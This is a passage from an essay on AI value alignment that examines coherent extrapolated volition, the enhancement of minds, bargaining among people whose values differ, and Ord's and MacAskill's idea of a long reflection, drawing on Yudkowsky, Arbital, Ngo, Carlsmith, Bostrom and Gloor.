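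This is a sensible defence of reflection as a way to avoid terrible outcomes. But it abandons the idea that reflection reveals what humanity wants, since an equally careful debate could have reached a different conclusion.

### Ways to enlarge a mind

The proposal also assumes that we know what it would mean for someone to think better. In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation, but an organism's fitness depends on almost everything about it and its surroundings. If Ngo is right, there may be no single correct way to enhance a person's mind. Giving her a better memory might lead to different values from giving her quicker reasoning or stronger emotions.

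Ngo also pointed out that people tend to identify with their deliberate reasoning and treat their intuitions as something to control. Someone who identifies with her intuitions instead may not regard a version of herself with far more powerful reasoning as an improvement, or even as herself.

Yudkowsky would let each person's own wishes guide the changes. He reduces Fred's hatred rather than his scruples because Fred wants to be rid of the hatred. This works when a person's wishes about herself agree, but when they conflict, the AI has to choose between them. Arbital concedes that giving a person more self-control raises the question of which parts of her should control the others.

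Defining wisdom as whatever a wiser person would call wisdom also risks circularity, because we would first have to know who was wiser. Yudkowsky suggests asking how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, using her answer to improve her further, and repeating this until the answer stops changing. But the answer may never stop changing, or it may settle differently for different starting points.

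A more modest version would enlarge a person's mind only a little, say by making her twice as clever and giving her ten times as much information and ten times as long to think. Different ways of doing this might produce the same wants, even if they would produce different ones when taken further. This small enlargement would be enough to correct Fred's mistake and probably many governments' mistakes, but we would learn little from it about what humanity should want in a thousand years.

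In a later comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about the mathematical study of ideal agents, Ngo said that on the general issue he now held something very close to the view he had criticized. He also said that researchers should treat ethics and sociology much more like physics. If he is right, there may be a privileged way to enlarge a mind, but someone would still have to find it.

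Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the more general view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. This had been his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it gives anyone an authoritative standard. A person can treat the opinions of various imagined selves as more or less authoritative, but she can't spend her whole life trying to match the self she would become, because she also has to decide who to be.

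*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) challenges the assumption, common in AI research, that preferences adequately represent human values. If that assumption is wrong, an extrapolation that starts from preferences will leave out some of what people care about, and more time to think may not restore it.

### Wants that never converge

Even if each person had a definite extrapolated volition, people's volitions might differ greatly. Small differences in values can matter more as people gain the power to act on them. Two friends may both love concerts, one mainly for the pleasure and the other mainly for the company. An ordinary concert gives them both what they want, but if they could redesign the world, one might choose solitary bliss for everyone and the other a hard life in close communities.

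Arbital's answer is to act where people's wishes agree and ignore the rest. If they seem to agree nowhere, the method of extrapolation is probably bad. That is plausible when the method finds no agreement even on a wish as basic as not being killed. But if we blame the method whenever it finds no agreement, we can never find out that people's wants don't converge. Arbital recognizes part of this danger. It warns that a method that passed after a dozen attempts would probably just have better-hidden flaws, and Yudkowsky would have allowed about three attempts.

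People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky thought it possible that 80% of humanity would, even on reflection, let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. Arbital proposes that the AI work out everyone's extrapolated wishes, then predict whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, find the result intolerable. If so, it would start again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a small group a veto over everyone else.

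Bargaining could protect minorities without giving anyone a special veto. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised a scheme for people torn between ethical theories. Each theory gets some influence, and most of it can go toward the decisions that matter most under that theory. Applied to groups of people, the scheme could let a minority that cared deeply about animals protect them if nobody else felt strongly about harming them.

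But a 2023 addition to Arbital's page describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found. In Bostrom's original version, if the parties reach no agreement, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, which the others consider 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If talks fail, the others have a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, an expected value of −0.01. Getting nothing would be slightly better, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

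Someone also has to choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital favours everyone now alive, mainly because this boundary is simple and includes everyone who could object. Another reader lists alternatives, including everyone who has ever lived, people weighted by their present influence, and people who would exist in future generations. Arbital's version counts the wishes of future people only if the living would want it to.

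### The long reflection

Humanity could spend a long time thinking about what it wants instead of predicting what it would conclude. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", where a catastrophe is very unlikely to destroy its long-term prospects, and then begin a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future would be best. Proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years, according to the entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can.

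In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), William MacAskill imagines a period in which perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value before they settle other stars or commit civilization to one direction. If Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, that is 0.002% of the time left, equivalent to about seven hours of a forty-year career. The delay may be worthwhile because later choices will be so consequential. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* points out that biology and scarce resources still limit what people can do.

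MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it. He would let AI systems offer arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but have people make the judgements, at least at first.

An AI that could predict people's views accurately could compare what they would conclude after learning things in many different orders, and find where those conclusions differ. Real people can learn things in only one order, and may end up approving of it because it shaped their values. But they can object along the way, and they don't have to trust a machine's account of what they would have said. The proposals partly overlap, since Yudkowsky would also leave options open where people's wishes are unpredictable, and wanted people to decide by direct vote once they were wise enough.

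MacAskill wants to fix as little as possible at the start. He would begin with changes that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, knowledge and empathy. Even these changes may not be neutral, because someone who thinks morality rests on obedience to a tradition may not want everyone to become more curious and more sympathetic to outsiders.

If well-informed people with so much time still disagreed, MacAskill would become more doubtful that there was a correct answer. He considers dividing the universe as a compromise. With ten trillion galaxies and ten billion people, each person would get about a thousand galaxies and could trade them. People wouldn't need to agree about values, but many care about what happens in other people's galaxies, particularly if someone uses theirs to torture conscious beings. Yudkowsky objected to starting with a division into individual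 shares because nobody could later reverse it.

Humanity may also be unable to postpone the important choices. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* examines whether humanity could reach a period of long reflection at all. The EA Forum entry reports the objection that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and the enhancement of human minds. Those are the decisions people were supposed to make during the reflection. For instance, creating a world government strong enough to stop every group from settling space would already determine much about how humanity lives.

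Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, criticizes the argument that people should focus on preventing extinction so that wiser descendants can decide what to do. He argues that if careful, compassionate people end up in control, they will avoid most of the worst futures anyway. He thinks the greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people have any control. Gloor still sees some value in keeping options open, since later generations will know more, but he thinks humanity could survive for millions of years without ever having the chance to reflect.
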